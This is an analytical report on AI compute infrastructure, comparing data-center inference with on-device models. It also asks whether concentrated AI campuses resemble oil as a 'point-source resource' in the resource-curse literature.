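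Real systems fall short of these ideal figures. Epoch AI compared its model with 111 test runs and concluded that a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips could produce about 400,000 tokens a second for short requests. That estimate assumes speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large one checks them in one pass. At 35 tokens a second per user, which Epoch AI considers the minimum for acceptable service, one rack could serve about 11,000 people at once. Moonshot charges $4 per million output tokens, so a 1,000-token answer costs less than half a cent, plus a charge for the prompt.

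Sharing a chip among many queries also saves energy. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan et al., 2025) reports that a small model with eight billion weights, running on one Nvidia B200 chip, used 6,449 joules per query when the chip handled one query at a time and 548 joules when it handled 64 at a time.

### Why inference can be spread out

Kimi's weights fit in the combined memory of three of the rack's 72 chips, though using the whole rack makes sharing more efficient. Different racks can serve different users without exchanging anything. If Abilene has 700 racks in each of its eight buildings, it could run 5,600 independent copies of the model, one per rack. Moving half of those copies to another state would not slow down any answer, whereas splitting a training run between two sites requires fast links and careful synchronisation.

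An operator with a few busy racks gets most of the savings from sharing hardware among users. A larger site can still be cheaper to build, and it can be easier to keep busy because one group of users may be active while another is asleep. When fewer people are using its models, a developer can also switch the site's chips to research, though this is useful only if enough of the chips are in one place or well connected.

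That flexibility depends on who controls the chips. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to Claude through their own cloud services, and Epoch AI notes that a model's developer may be unable to move that capacity to research. The cloud company decides where to put those chips and may prefer its existing data centers to a new campus.

### How much distance matters

For most chatbots, the delay from distance is too short to notice, although companies that build small data centers in cities often argue that AI has to run near its users. A signal in optical fibre takes at least 15 milliseconds to travel 1,500 km and back. Real connections can take twice as long, as in Nvidia's test between Chicago and Ashburn, but even 30 milliseconds is far less than the time a model takes to write an answer.

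The distance between a user and a data center adds little to the time a model takes to answer. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a leading model wrote about 100 words a second, but in its 2026 spot checks several leading models were slower, at 30 to 60 tokens a second. At 35 tokens a second, a 1,000-token answer takes 29 seconds, and a 15-millisecond delay adds 0.05% to that. A round trip between Texas and Tokyo takes about 100 milliseconds, which adds less than half a percent. Epoch AI estimates that even a data center on the Moon would add only about two seconds.

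Most of the delay also occurs only once. The service sends the answer as the model writes it, so a distant user sees the first word slightly later and the rest at the normal speed.

Distance matters more in a spoken conversation, where people expect a reply within a few tenths of a second. A round trip of 15 milliseconds uses little of that time, but one of 100 milliseconds across an ocean could make the conversation feel slow. This is a reason to build data centers on each continent, though not in every city.

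Machines that react to their surroundings can tolerate much less delay. A robot that adjusts its movements 100 times a second has ten milliseconds for each adjustment, less than light needs for the 1,500 km round trip. A car at 108 km/h moves 45 centimetres in 15 milliseconds and may also lose its connection in a tunnel. Epoch AI names autonomous vehicles and AI-driven video games as possible exceptions to its general conclusion. The fast controls have to run on the machine or nearby, but a distant model could still plan the route or interpret a spoken instruction.

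Data-residency laws require some kinds of data to stay in a particular country, so a data center 50 km away may be illegal to use if it is across a border. These laws can spread inference among countries because a country needs only a few racks to run a model. Within a country, however, one large campus could meet the requirement as well as 20 small sites.

AI agents further weaken the case for nearby data centers. An agent works through many steps on its own, such as reading files, writing code and running tests. If a task takes an hour and the agent contacts a model 1,500 km away 200 times, the signals spend a total of three seconds in the fibre. If the agent's files and tools are in the same data center as the model, that delay disappears, and the user's distance matters only at the start and end of the task.

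For most language models, cheap power and available chips matter more in siting inference than closeness to users. Companies can therefore run inference in remote places, including the campuses they use for training.

### How developers divide their compute

OpenAI used about half of its compute for inference in 2025 and about half for research and development, which includes training, according to Epoch AI's analysis of reported figures. In 2024, more of it went to research and development than to inference. OpenAI's total capacity more than quadrupled during 2025, so its inference capacity probably grew even faster.

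The 50% figure probably leaves out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Counting them could raise the inference share to as much as 60%.

Anthropic spent most of its 2025 compute budget on research and training. Epoch AI also estimates that running Claude through other companies' cloud services used about 10% of Anthropic's compute. Anthropic reportedly paid its cloud partners $360 million as their share of the revenue from those services. This was probably 20 to 40% of what customers had paid, so the services brought in roughly $1 billion, or 20 to 25% of Anthropic's inference revenue. If the other inference earned as much per chip, inference as a whole would have used 40 to 50% of its compute, which is consistent with research and training using the larger share.

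The accounts can be misleading about what the chips do, because much of reinforcement learning is technically inference but counts as research. A developer that reports using half of its compute for research could therefore spread more than half of its work across separate sites.

Recommender systems, which use much of the world's other AI compute, also have to answer requests from users. The OpenAI and Anthropic figures don't cover how the owners of those systems divide their chips between training and inference.

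### Inference on the largest campuses

Developers don't publish the split between training and inference at individual sites. The best direct evidence comes from Colossus 1, which SpaceXAI built for training. Anthropic rented it at least partly to serve customers, and plans to use it to raise its subscribers' usage limits.

SpaceXAI's own figures also suggest that large campuses run inference. At the end of 2025, only about 10% of its compute was outside Memphis. If it used half of its compute for inference, as OpenAI did, at least four-fifths of that inference compute must have been in Memphis. SpaceXAI may have used a smaller share for inference because it had fewer customers, but any share above about 10% would have required some of the Memphis chips.

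The compute totals are consistent with almost any split between research and serving customers at Abilene and New Carlisle. Each site had less than half of its main user's compute at the end of 2025, so OpenAI could have used all of Abilene for research, and Anthropic all of New Carlisle, while serving customers from elsewhere. Calling Abilene a "training site" is therefore a guess about what OpenAI does there.

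With short requests and a model like Kimi K2.6, Abilene's 5,600 racks could generate about 2.2 billion tokens a second, or 400,000 per rack. Google said in 2026 that its platforms were processing 1.2 billion tokens a second, probably including prompts. Epoch AI estimates that about 130 million of those were output. By this rough calculation, Abilene could generate 17 times as much text as all of Google's services.

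With long prompts of 128,000 tokens, which Epoch AI uses to represent heavy use of agents, each rack produces only about a fortieth as many tokens as with shorter ones. Abilene's output would fall to less than 60 million tokens a second. Whether a few campuses could serve most of the world therefore depends on what people ask the models to do.

### What limits a phone or PC

Phones and laptops could take some of this work out of data centers altogether, but memory severely limits the models they can run. At four bits, or half a byte, per weight, a model with eight billion weights takes up 4 GB. The iPhone 16 Pro has 8 GB of memory and reads it at 60 GB a second, according to Saad-Falcon and colleagues. The fastest it could produce tokens is therefore:

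60 GB per second ÷ 4 GB per token = 15 tokens per second

That is around 11 words a second, which is faster than most people read but slow for a model that reasons at length before answering. If the model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning, the user waits at least five and a half minutes for the answer to begin. The model also takes up half of the phone's memory, which it shares with the operating system and other apps.

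A smaller model is faster, and one with three billion four-bit weights could reach 40 tokens a second with the same memory. Dubach, a technology commentator, gives 30 tokens a second for the three-billion-weight model on the newer iPhone 17, which is reasonably close since no device reaches its theoretical limit.

Long prompts cause a further delay. Processing 8,000 tokens with the eight-billion-weight model takes about 1.3 × 10^14 operations. The iPhone 16 Pro's AI processor is rated at 35 trillion operations a second, so it would take at least 3.7 seconds to produce the first word. A 25,000-token prompt from a coding agent would take more than 11 seconds.

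A trillion-weight model is far too large for any phone. Its 500 GB would fill the memory of 62 iPhones. Even with enough memory, a phone could produce fewer than four tokens a second, because it would have to read 16 GB of weights for each token.

For PCs, the amount of memory is a bigger obstacle than its speed. Apple's M4 Max desktop computer has 128 GB of memory and reads it at 546 GB a second, which would be fast enough to generate about 34 tokens a second with Kimi K2.6 if the model fit. Some consumer computers now have 512 GB, so Kimi K2.6 would fit, but with only 12 GB left for everything else. Dell's largest AI workstation has 748 GB, but it uses an Nvidia data center chip.

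A personal computer also can't batch requests from hundreds of users. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that the B200 gave 1.6 to 2.3 times as many correct answers per joule as the M4 Max when each handled one query at a time. Combining those measurements with their results for 64 simultaneous queries gives the data center chip an advantage of about 30 times. These figures count only the energy used by the graphics chips, but including cooling and the rest of the computer would not close so large a gap.

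A compressed version of the four-billion-weight Qwen3 model used about 350 joules per query on the iPhone 16 Pro and 840 on the M4 Max. A phone battery holds around 50,000 joules, enough for roughly 140 such queries if the phone did nothing else.

### What local models can answer

Saad-Falcon and colleagues also provide the best evidence of what local models can do. They tested more than 20 models, each using at most 20 billion weights per token, on about a million queries. Half were messages people had sent to ChatGPT, and most of the others were reasoning questions. The share of queries that the best single model answered successfully rose from 23.2% in 2023 to 48.7% in 2024 and 71.3% in 2025.

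The study's headline figure of 88.7% is higher, but it depends on a perfect selector picking the best of the 20-odd models for each query. In practice, the right model isn't known in advance, and few people have room for all of them. The 71.3% figure is more realistic, although it too requires a powerful computer. The winning model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, ran on an M4 Max with 128 GB of memory.

For the ChatGPT messages, a local answer counted as successful if another AI model judged it at least as good as the answer from Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model. That is a lower bar than matching the best commercial models of the time. The study is also inconsistent about which kind of query is harder. One comparison gives 88.9% for chat and 64.9% for reasoning, while another gives 78.2% for chat and 80.9% for reasoning.

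Results on a phone were much worse. The four-billion-weight Qwen3 model answered 38% of a sample of queries correctly on the iPhone 16 Pro and took 37 seconds per query. On the M4 Max it answered 44.5% correctly in 3.5 seconds. The phone was about ten times slower, close to what the formula predicts from the ninefold difference in memory bandwidth. With less compression, the model's accuracy on the phone rose to 42.5%, but each query took more than a minute and a half.

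Saad-Falcon and colleagues also ran 245 multi-step agent tasks. MiniMax-M2.5, an open-weight model, completed 37.5% of the computer-terminal tasks on the M4 Max and 39.7% on a data center server. On general tasks with tools, it completed 14.2% on the M4 Max and 16.4% on the server. Running the model locally reduced accuracy only slightly but took about 11 times as long. The test compared the same model on different machines, so it doesn't show how a local agent compares with the best commercial ones.

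Local models failed on 95% of the reasoning queries at the study's highest difficulty level, and they improved more slowly on these than on easier queries. The main tests did not include long conversations, images or very long documents.

### How far local models lag

Another measure of local models is how long they take to match the best models. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the leading ones of six to twelve months earlier. For example, a version of Qwen3 with about 30 billion weights scored 53 in late July 2025 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. OpenAI's o1 had scored 52 the previous December. But GPT-5 came out about a week after the Qwen model and scored 69.

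Epoch AI warns that the lag in everyday use may be longer, because developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular tests. The models also have to fit on a graphics card, and most people don't own one.

The best open-weight models of any size are closer to the frontier. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put their lag at four months since January 2026, slightly more than in October 2025. Other Epoch AI figures suggest a longer lag. In late May 2026, it considered Kimi K2.6 the most capable open-weight model but rated it close to GPT-5, which was then more than nine months old. Publishing a model's weights lets more companies run it, but the best open-weight models mostly need data center hardware.

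The models that do fit have improved quickly. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a community article, tracks the best open-weight model that runs on a MacBook Pro with 128 GB of memory. Its score on the Artificial Analysis index rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026, though the laptop's maximum memory stayed the same. The latest model fits only after heavy compression, which can make its answers worse. Doubling the score doesn't mean doubling intelligence, although the article describes the change as intelligence doubling every 10.7 months.

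Some people expect the trend to continue on cheaper machines. In *The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026), a speaker who promotes local AI forecasts that a model running on a 32 GB graphics card will match GLM 5.2, a large open-weight model, in roughly 18 months. That seems possible given recent progress, but the best models in data centers will also have improved by then.

A constant lag can still leave a large difference in ability. If leading models improve quickly, a model six months behind may be unable to do the newest and most valuable tasks, though the lag may make no difference for a recipe or a short email.

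### How much AI use runs on devices

There seems to be no reliable public estimate of the share of AI use that takes place on personal devices. Cloud companies can count the tokens they process, but nobody has a similar count for phones and laptops. Sales figures are a poor substitute, because most devices with AI chips spend little time running language models.

Envisioning's *On-Device AI & Edge Inference*, a brief technology profile, says that companies shipped hundreds of millions of phones, PCs and other devices with AI chips in 2025. An H100 has about 57 times the rated speed of the iPhone 16 Pro's AI processor, so on paper 300 million such phones would equal about 5.3 million H100e, or 15% of the roughly 36 million H100e in the world's data centers in late 2026. Adding the phones to the total would lower the share of the five largest campuses from 13.5% to about 12%.

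But those phones can't pool their memory to run a large model, and their AI chips are idle most of the day. If each phone produced 15 tokens a second for five minutes a day, 300 million of them would average about 16 million tokens a second. All cloud providers together process about 5 billion a second, including prompts, according to an estimate from the newsletter Exponential View, cited by Epoch AI. The comparison is rough, but it shows that the number of devices is a poor measure of how much AI work they do.

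PC makers have had trouble getting people to use the chips. The market research firm IDC (2026) concluded that software companies had failed to adopt the NPU (neural processing unit), the part of a PC's processor designed for AI. It also found that the expected savings over the cloud had not appeared and that cloud AI "remained vastly superior". IDC still expects AI agents to give PCs another chance.

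A request made on a phone may run in a data center. Apple's small model works on the phone itself, but Dubach reports that Apple also has access to Google's Gemini model in its own data centers. If the phone sends a difficult question there, the data center does most of the computation, even though the user never leaves the Apple app. An agent program can also run on a laptop while sending every prompt to a cloud model. Counting users of "AI phones" or local agent programs would therefore overstate how much inference runs on personal devices.

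### Will local models replace data centers?

Supporters of local AI expect devices to take over routine requests. Saad-Falcon and colleagues compare this to the move from mainframes to personal computers, which succeeded once PCs were good enough for most needs, long before they matched mainframes. Local models also work without an internet connection and can keep private data on the device.

Much of the industry's support for on-device inference comes from companies that would benefit from it. Qualcomm (2025), which makes phone chips, argues for dividing inference between devices and the cloud. According to PYMNTS's *Edge AI Is Gaining on the Cloud*, device and chip makers made a similar case at the CES consumer electronics show, though they expected training to stay in large data centers. In the opinion piece *Where will AI inference happen?*, industry analyst Madden predicts a thriving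 market for cooperating AI devices in ten years.

*AI beyond data centers* (2025), by the consultancy Access Partnership, forecasts a shortfall in inference capacity by 2030 equal to 130% of all planned data center capacity. The forecast assumes that demand will keep growing even if there are too few chips to serve it. In practice, prices would rise and some users would give up, wait or choose smaller models, so the forecast is better evidence that capacity will fall short than of how large the shortfall will be.

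Epoch AI also expects a shortage. It estimates that the world's inference capacity is growing 3.4-fold a year for a model of fixed size, while the number of tokens people use is growing about tenfold. At those rates, the ratio of demand to supply would almost triple each year. Epoch AI expects the largest models to become more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller ones.

But smaller models can also run in data centers. Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated a system that sent easy queries to small models on M4 Max computers and the rest to a large model in the cloud. When the system chose the right model 80% of the time, it used 64% less energy and cost 59% less than sending every query to the large model. They attribute most of the savings to the smaller models, not to the local hardware. A data center could run the same small models for many users at once and probably save more.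 Shortages alone may therefore lead companies to serve cheaper models without moving them out of the data center.

Demand for the best models is the main reason to expect most computing to stay in data centers. Larger models take more compute to run as well as to train, as the policy expert Lennart Heim explains in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. Software engineers already use them heavily. Epoch AI reports that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month and that some engineers at Apple may spend up to $300 a day. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used it that much, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. With very long prompts, all of Nvidia's newest chips at the end of 2025 could have supplied only about 500 million a second.

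The two forecasts can both be right, because one is mainly about the number of requests and the other about the amount of computing. The actual mix of requests is unknown, but consider a case where 80 of every 100 answers involve short prompts and the other 20 involve prompts of 128,000 tokens. By Epoch AI's estimates, answering a long prompt takes about 40 times as much chip time as giving an equally long answer to a short one, so the 20 long-prompt answers would account for 91% of the total. Moving all 80 short-prompt answers to phones would reduce the data centers' work by only 9%.

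Local models will therefore probably take over many requests before they noticeably reduce the need for data centers. A bigger change would require personal devices that can run capable agents on long tasks, which takes much more memory than phones have today. Saad-Falcon and colleagues warn that rising memory prices could slow this change. Cheaper AI could also lead people to use more of it, for example by running agents all day on a laptop, and the new uses might send more work to the cloud than local models had taken from it.

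## Whether AI compute is a point-source resource

As long as most AI work runs in data centers, whoever controls the largest campuses controls an important part of the supply. Social scientists have studied a similar situation in countries that depend on oil and minerals, which they call point-source resources. AI compute resembles these resources in its cost, its small number of owners and the largest site's share of the world total. But companies choose where to build a campus, and its chips lose most of their value within years.

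### What the term means

The idea of a point-source resource comes from research on the resource curse, the claim that countries rich in natural resources tend to do worse in the long run than others. Paul Krugman credits the geographer Richard Auty with coining the term "resource curse" in 1993 and calls the claim "familiar though controversial". In *How Natural Resources Affect Economic Development* (2000), Auty argued that "point" resources such as minerals can distort an economy more than "diffuse" ones such as crops. Mining revenue goes mostly to one or two large firms, a small group of well-paid miners and the government. The rest of the country benefits mainly through taxes and public spending, so policy failures become more likely and more damaging.

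*The Varieties of Resource Experience* (Isham, Woolcock and colleagues, 2005) defines point-source resources as those extracted from a narrow geographic or economic base, such as oil, minerals and plantation crops like sugar. It classes rice and wheat from small family farms as diffuse, and coffee and cocoa as a separate category because they grow on both plantations and small farms.

A third definition comes from research on war. During the 1990s, many armed groups replaced their Cold War sponsors' money with revenue from oil, timber and gems, according to *The Political Ecology of War* (Le Billon, 2001). Le Billon's later chapter, *The Geography of "Resource Wars"*, defines point resources as those found in small areas, where capital-intensive industries can extract them with few workers. Diffuse resources cover large areas, and exploiting them often employs many people.

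These definitions sometimes conflict. Isham and colleagues count diamonds as point-source, but Le Billon treats diamonds scattered along riverbeds as diffuse, because people can dig for them over a wide area with simple tools. He also counts plantation crops as diffuse. The economists care mostly about who collects the revenue, while Le Billon cares mostly about who could seize the resource by force.

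A gigawatt campus fits all three definitions fairly well. Abilene has about $310 million of capital per worker if 100 people run it, and $31 million even with the 1,000 jobs that Oracle promised.

### How a point source could weaken a state

The best-known explanation is the rentier effect, named after states that live on rents, the income from owning a resource. Isham and colleagues describe three consequences when a government can easily collect revenue from a few places. It has less need to tax its people, who therefore have less reason to organise and demand something in return. It can buy off critics with jobs, benefits or bribes, and it can pay police and soldiers to repress those who still object.

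Two other explanations concern the structure of society. An elite whose income comes from a mine or plantation may resist new industries because factory owners and city workers could become rivals for power. Plantations also tie workers to a landowner, whereas small farmers deal with one another as equals and can more easily cooperate to demand better government.

Le Billon argues that rebels can sell river diamonds themselves but can rarely run an oil field, which needs investors and buyers who deal only with a recognised government. An armed group that wants the oil money therefore has to take over the capital or create its own state. Le Billon presents this as a tendency, and the evidence on resource types and conflict is mixed. *Natural Resource Types and Conflict Termination Initiatives* summarises studies that link oil in a conflict area to more battle deaths, but oil elsewhere in the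 same country to fewer.

A running campus is more like an oil field than diamonds in a riverbed, because an armed group would need electricity, cooling, software and skilled staff to use it. But the chips themselves are easier to loot, because they are small and valuable, and a thief could sell them without keeping the campus running.

### Evidence that point-source exporters have weaker institutions

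Isham and colleagues tested the theory on 90 developing countries. They first sorted them by their two leading exports in 1985, which gave 45 point-source exporters, 18 diffuse, 18 coffee and cocoa, and 9 manufacturing. They also measured each country's dependence on each type of export in 1980:

index = sum of net exports in the category ÷ sum of the absolute net exports in all categories

The index runs from −1 to 1. A country whose only trade was $60 million in net oil exports and $40 million in net machinery imports would have an index of 60 ÷ (60 + 40), or 0.6.

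The researchers then used regressions to compare the indices with six measures of government quality from around 2000, holding constant factors such as income, schooling, language, region and openness to trade. Higher scores in the table mean better government. The last column gives the estimated change in the score if the point-source index rose by one.

| Measure | Average, diffuse exporters | Average, point-source exporters | Estimated effect of point-source index |
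|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of law | −0.40 | −0.40 | −1.48 |
| Political stability | −0.27 | −0.40 | −2.09 |
| Government effectiveness | −0.45 | −0.35 | −1.47 |
| Absence of corruption | −0.37 | −0.36 | −0.95 |
| Regulation | −0.14 | −0.19 | −1.09 |
| Property rights (different scale) | 3.53 | 3.28 | −1.22 |

The point-source index has a statistically significant effect on all six measures, while the index of diffuse exports has no significant effect on any of them. If Angola's point-source index had been about as low as Cameroon's, the model would predict a rule-of-law score 0.39 higher, more than half the standard deviation among these countries.

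Isham and colleagues also found that better institutions were associated with faster growth. From 1975 to 1997, income per person grew by 0.5% a year in point-source exporters, 1.6% in diffuse exporters and 4.6% in exporters of manufactures. *When does natural resource abundance lead to a resource curse?* (Murshed, 2004) followed countries over time and likewise concluded that point-source resources hold back democracy and institutions.

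### Weaknesses in the evidence

The simple averages give little support to the theory. Point-source and diffuse exporters had the same average score for rule of law, and point-source exporters scored slightly higher on government effectiveness. The large differences appear only in the regressions, so they depend on the choice of controls.

Controlling for income is a particular problem because oil can make a country rich even if its institutions are weak, whereas a country without oil usually needs better institutions to become equally rich. An oil exporter could therefore have worse institutions than a country with the same income even if oil had done nothing to weaken them.

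Causation could also run the other way, since good government may help a country develop other industries and so depend less on minerals. Isham and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but consider it less of a problem for comparisons between types of resources, because geology largely determines where oil is. They also measured exports about 20 years before most of the government scores. This gap helps only partly, because weak institutions can last much longer.

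Some of the classifications are debatable. Tobacco was the leading export of both Malawi and Zimbabwe, yet Malawi counts as a point-source exporter and Zimbabwe as a diffuse one. Malaysia also counts as diffuse, although crude oil was its largest export. These choices affect the averages but not the regressions, which use the continuous index.

The growth gap also depends on the period. Point-source exporters grew faster than diffuse exporters before 1975, at 3.1% a year against 2.0%, but the two groups grew at nearly the same rate from 1957 to 1997. This fits the view of Isham and colleagues that weak institutions did the most harm after the economic shocks of the 1970s, but not a simple rule that oil and minerals slow growth.

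Auty did not think resources determine a country's fate. Botswana has diamonds and a successful democracy, and many resource-rich countries grew quickly between 1870 and 1913. Ghana and Malaysia both had diffuse resources and similar institutions at independence, but Ghana's economy collapsed in the 1960s while Malaysia's prospered. *Curse or Blessing*, published by the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, goes further and argues that institutions essentially determine whether resources help or harm a country.

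A more basic limitation for AI is that Isham and colleagues included only countries with incomes below $10,000 per person in 1985. About three-quarters of the world's AI compute is in the United States, and their results provide little evidence about what a new source of wealth does to a rich, established democracy.

### The largest campus and the largest oil field

Ghawar in Saudi Arabia is the world's largest conventional oil field. In a 2019 bond prospectus, the state oil company Saudi Aramco gave the field's maximum sustainable capacity as 3.8 million barrels a day at the end of 2018. The world was then producing about 100 million barrels a day of oil and other liquid fuels, including about 83 million of crude. Ghawar's capacity was about 3.8% of world liquids production, or 4.6% of crude production.

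Epoch AI's estimates put Colossus 2, the largest campus, at about 4% of the world's AI capacity in late November 2026. The largest oil field has about the same share of the world's oil, though the figure for Colossus 2 is less certain.

Comparing the five largest sites gives a similar result. No oil field other than Ghawar had a capacity of much more than 2 million barrels a day, so the five largest fields could have produced at most about 12% of all liquids, or 14% of crude. The five largest AI campuses have about 13% of the world's AI compute.

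Wheat production is much less concentrated than AI compute. Farmers grow wheat on about 220 million hectares worldwide, so even a 100,000-hectare farm would have less than 0.05% of the land. Colossus 2's share of AI capacity is more than 80 times as large.

The shares change when measured against a country's or a company's total instead of the world's. Aramco put its total capacity at 12 million barrels a day, which was nearly all of Saudi Arabia's.

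| Share of | Ghawar, end of 2018 | Colossus 2, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| World capacity | 4–5% | About 4% |
| Host country's capacity | About 32% | About 5% |
| Owner's capacity | 32% | About 80% |

The figure for Colossus 2's host country is based on the assumption that the United States still has three-quarters of the world's AI compute. The figure for Colossus 2's owner, SpaceXAI, includes chips that the company rents to competitors.

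A site's share of the world's AI compute is the right measure for judging whether an accident or attack there could cause a global shortage. By that measure, AI compute is about as concentrated as oil. A government that wants to pressure a company needs to know how much of that company's compute is within its reach. New Carlisle had about 40% of Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025, probably falling to around 20% a year later, so losing it would hurt Anthropic far more than it would hurt the world.

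A campus's importance in national politics depends on its share of the country's AI compute. The United States has so many campuses that none is as important to it as the Ghawar oil field is to Saudi Arabia. A smaller country could depend much more on one site. If a campus the size of New Carlisle had been in any European country in June 2026, it would have held more than half of the continent's known AI compute.

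However, none of these shares measures what the resource-curse studies measured. A country with a thousand small oil wells can depend on oil as much as one with a single giant field. Isham and colleagues' index is based on a country's exports, and the rentier effect depends on where its government gets its revenue. A high share at one site makes compute easier to control, but it does not show that a government relies on compute for revenue.

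### A few owners

Ownership is far more concentrated than location. According to Epoch AI, the five hyperscalers owned 63% of the world's AI compute in the first quarter of 2024 and 71% in the last quarter of 2025. The data leave out some smaller chipmakers, so they could overstate the hyperscalers' share.

The same formula used for sites gives an effective number of owners. If the five companies had equal shares of the 71%, each would have 14.2%, and the sum of their squared shares would be 0.101. Unequal shares or other large owners would increase the sum. The effective number of owners, which is the inverse of the sum, was therefore at most about 10, compared with roughly 180 for sites in late 2026. In early 2024 it could have been as high as 13.

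Oil is less concentrated by company than AI compute. Aramco accounts for about 12% of the world's liquid fuels and no other producer comes close, so the five largest together account for well under 60%. Oil and AI compute are similar, however, in the share held by their largest sites.

The revenue from a point-source resource is easy to control. *Natural Resource Dependence and Economic Performance in the 1970-2000 Period* (2011) calls such revenue "concentrated and capturable". A tax on five companies could reach most of the world's AI compute, even if they spread it over thousands of buildings. The companies are all American, so the United States is much better placed to collect that tax than a country that only hosts some of their campuses.

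Governments that host AI campuses often collect less revenue from them than they could. The campuses belong to private companies that can build in another state or country, so governments offer tax breaks to attract them. By contrast, Saudi Arabia owns its oil, and companies that extract a point-source resource usually pay the government for access to the land.

### Why a campus is not an oil field

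Le Billon notes that extraction, unlike manufacturing, cannot be relocated. A campus is closer to a factory, at least until construction begins. OpenAI could decline more capacity at Abilene and put it elsewhere, while Aramco can produce Ghawar's oil only at Ghawar. Because developers can choose the site, the resource-curse evidence is also harder to apply to AI. Isham and colleagues argue that geology, rather than governments, determined where the oil was, but governments clearly influence where campuses go through permits, taxes and the reliability of their courts and grids.

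A campus also loses value much faster than an oil field. Ghawar has produced oil since 1951, but servers last only a few years, and their share of the world's compute falls even while they still work. If the world total keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, a campus that has 4.1% of it and installs no new chips will have 1.6% after one year and 0.6% after two. A government that seized Colossus 2 would soon control a minor site unless it could also buy new chips.

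Chipmakers could replace all the compute at Colossus 2 in about five weeks at their sales rate in the third quarter of 2025. But other customers would be competing for the same chips, and a replacement campus would take at least a year to build.

Moving the work is even faster. A saved training run includes the optimizer's data and might be eight times as large as the model, but sending one for a trillion-parameter model over a 100 Gbit/s link would take only about 21 minutes. A company with suitable chips ready at another site could resume training or inference there within hours.

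That requires spare chips, and a developer short of compute may have few. Moving a model to another campus also does not replace the lost capacity, so some other work has to stop. Similarly, oil buyers can buy from another field if Ghawar shuts down, but there is less oil for everyone.

### What keeps a campus in place

The argument for treating a campus as a fixed resource is that its power supply is hard to replace elsewhere. About a third of a campus's cost goes on buildings, land and utility works, which the owner cannot move. The owner could move the servers, but only to another site with enough electricity and cooling, and the waits for grid connections and turbines make such sites scarce.

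The companies' own decisions support this. The users changed at both Abilene's expansion site and Colossus 1, but the sites with power remained valuable. Because owners replace chips every few years, the power connection and permits may be the lasting resource.

A company also loses bargaining power once it invests. Before construction, it can make governments compete for the project. After it has spent billions on a site, leaving is expensive, so the government can demand higher taxes or impose new rules. Economists call this the obsolescing bargain. Le Billon describes an extreme form in war zones, where mining and oil companies often pay whoever is in power to protect their investments.

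The government's advantage is probably weaker with AI than with oil because the company has to keep buying chips and can install the next generation elsewhere. It can leave the existing servers running, but within two or three years the old site would matter much less. The company is therefore tied to a campus for about as long as it takes to build another one. That is long enough to matter in a war or a regulatory dispute, but short compared with the life of an oil field.

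### The intelligence curse

Some writers expect AI to have the political effects of oil. Drago and Laine's essay series *Intelligence Curse* (2025) describes a future in which AI can do most human work. Governments and companies would then earn their money from AI instead of from workers, and would have less reason to pay for schools, health care or a welfare state. The essays compare AI to coal and oil because it needs immense capital and a few companies and states are likely to control it.

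Physical concentration plays only a small part in the argument. The essays are about who controls AI and who receives the income, and they would apply equally to five companies with a thousand small data centers each. Location matters mainly because it helps determine which governments can tax or seize the hardware. A country that hosts a foreign company's campus might get little of the income, while the company's home country might get much more.

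*Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, makes a similar comparison with rentier states. It claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This describes Oman poorly, since child deaths there fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births between 1971 and 2010, according to research that Drago and Laine quote. Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person and did far worse. Drago and Laine accept that resource wealth can coexist with generous public services, but they doubt that autocratic rulers would keep providing those services once AI made revolts less dangerous to them.

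A critic of *The Intelligence Curse* on the forum LessWrong questions the assumption that a handful of actors would hold roughly equal AI systems in a stable balance, and argues that Norway and the Congo differ in too many ways to show what saved Norway from the resource curse. The current distribution of compute supports the essays' claim that there would be few owners, but gives less support to the idea of a stable balance, since five different companies held the record for the largest site within two years.

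Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. Oil provides about 30% of government revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia, while all corporate taxes together provided 11.5% in the average rich country in 2022. Some local governments already rely on data centers for a larger share of their revenue than Norway gets from oil. Loudoun County in Virginia expects data centers of all kinds to provide 40% of its revenue in 2027, but its moratorium on new ones suggests that this dependence has not made it do whatever the industry wants.
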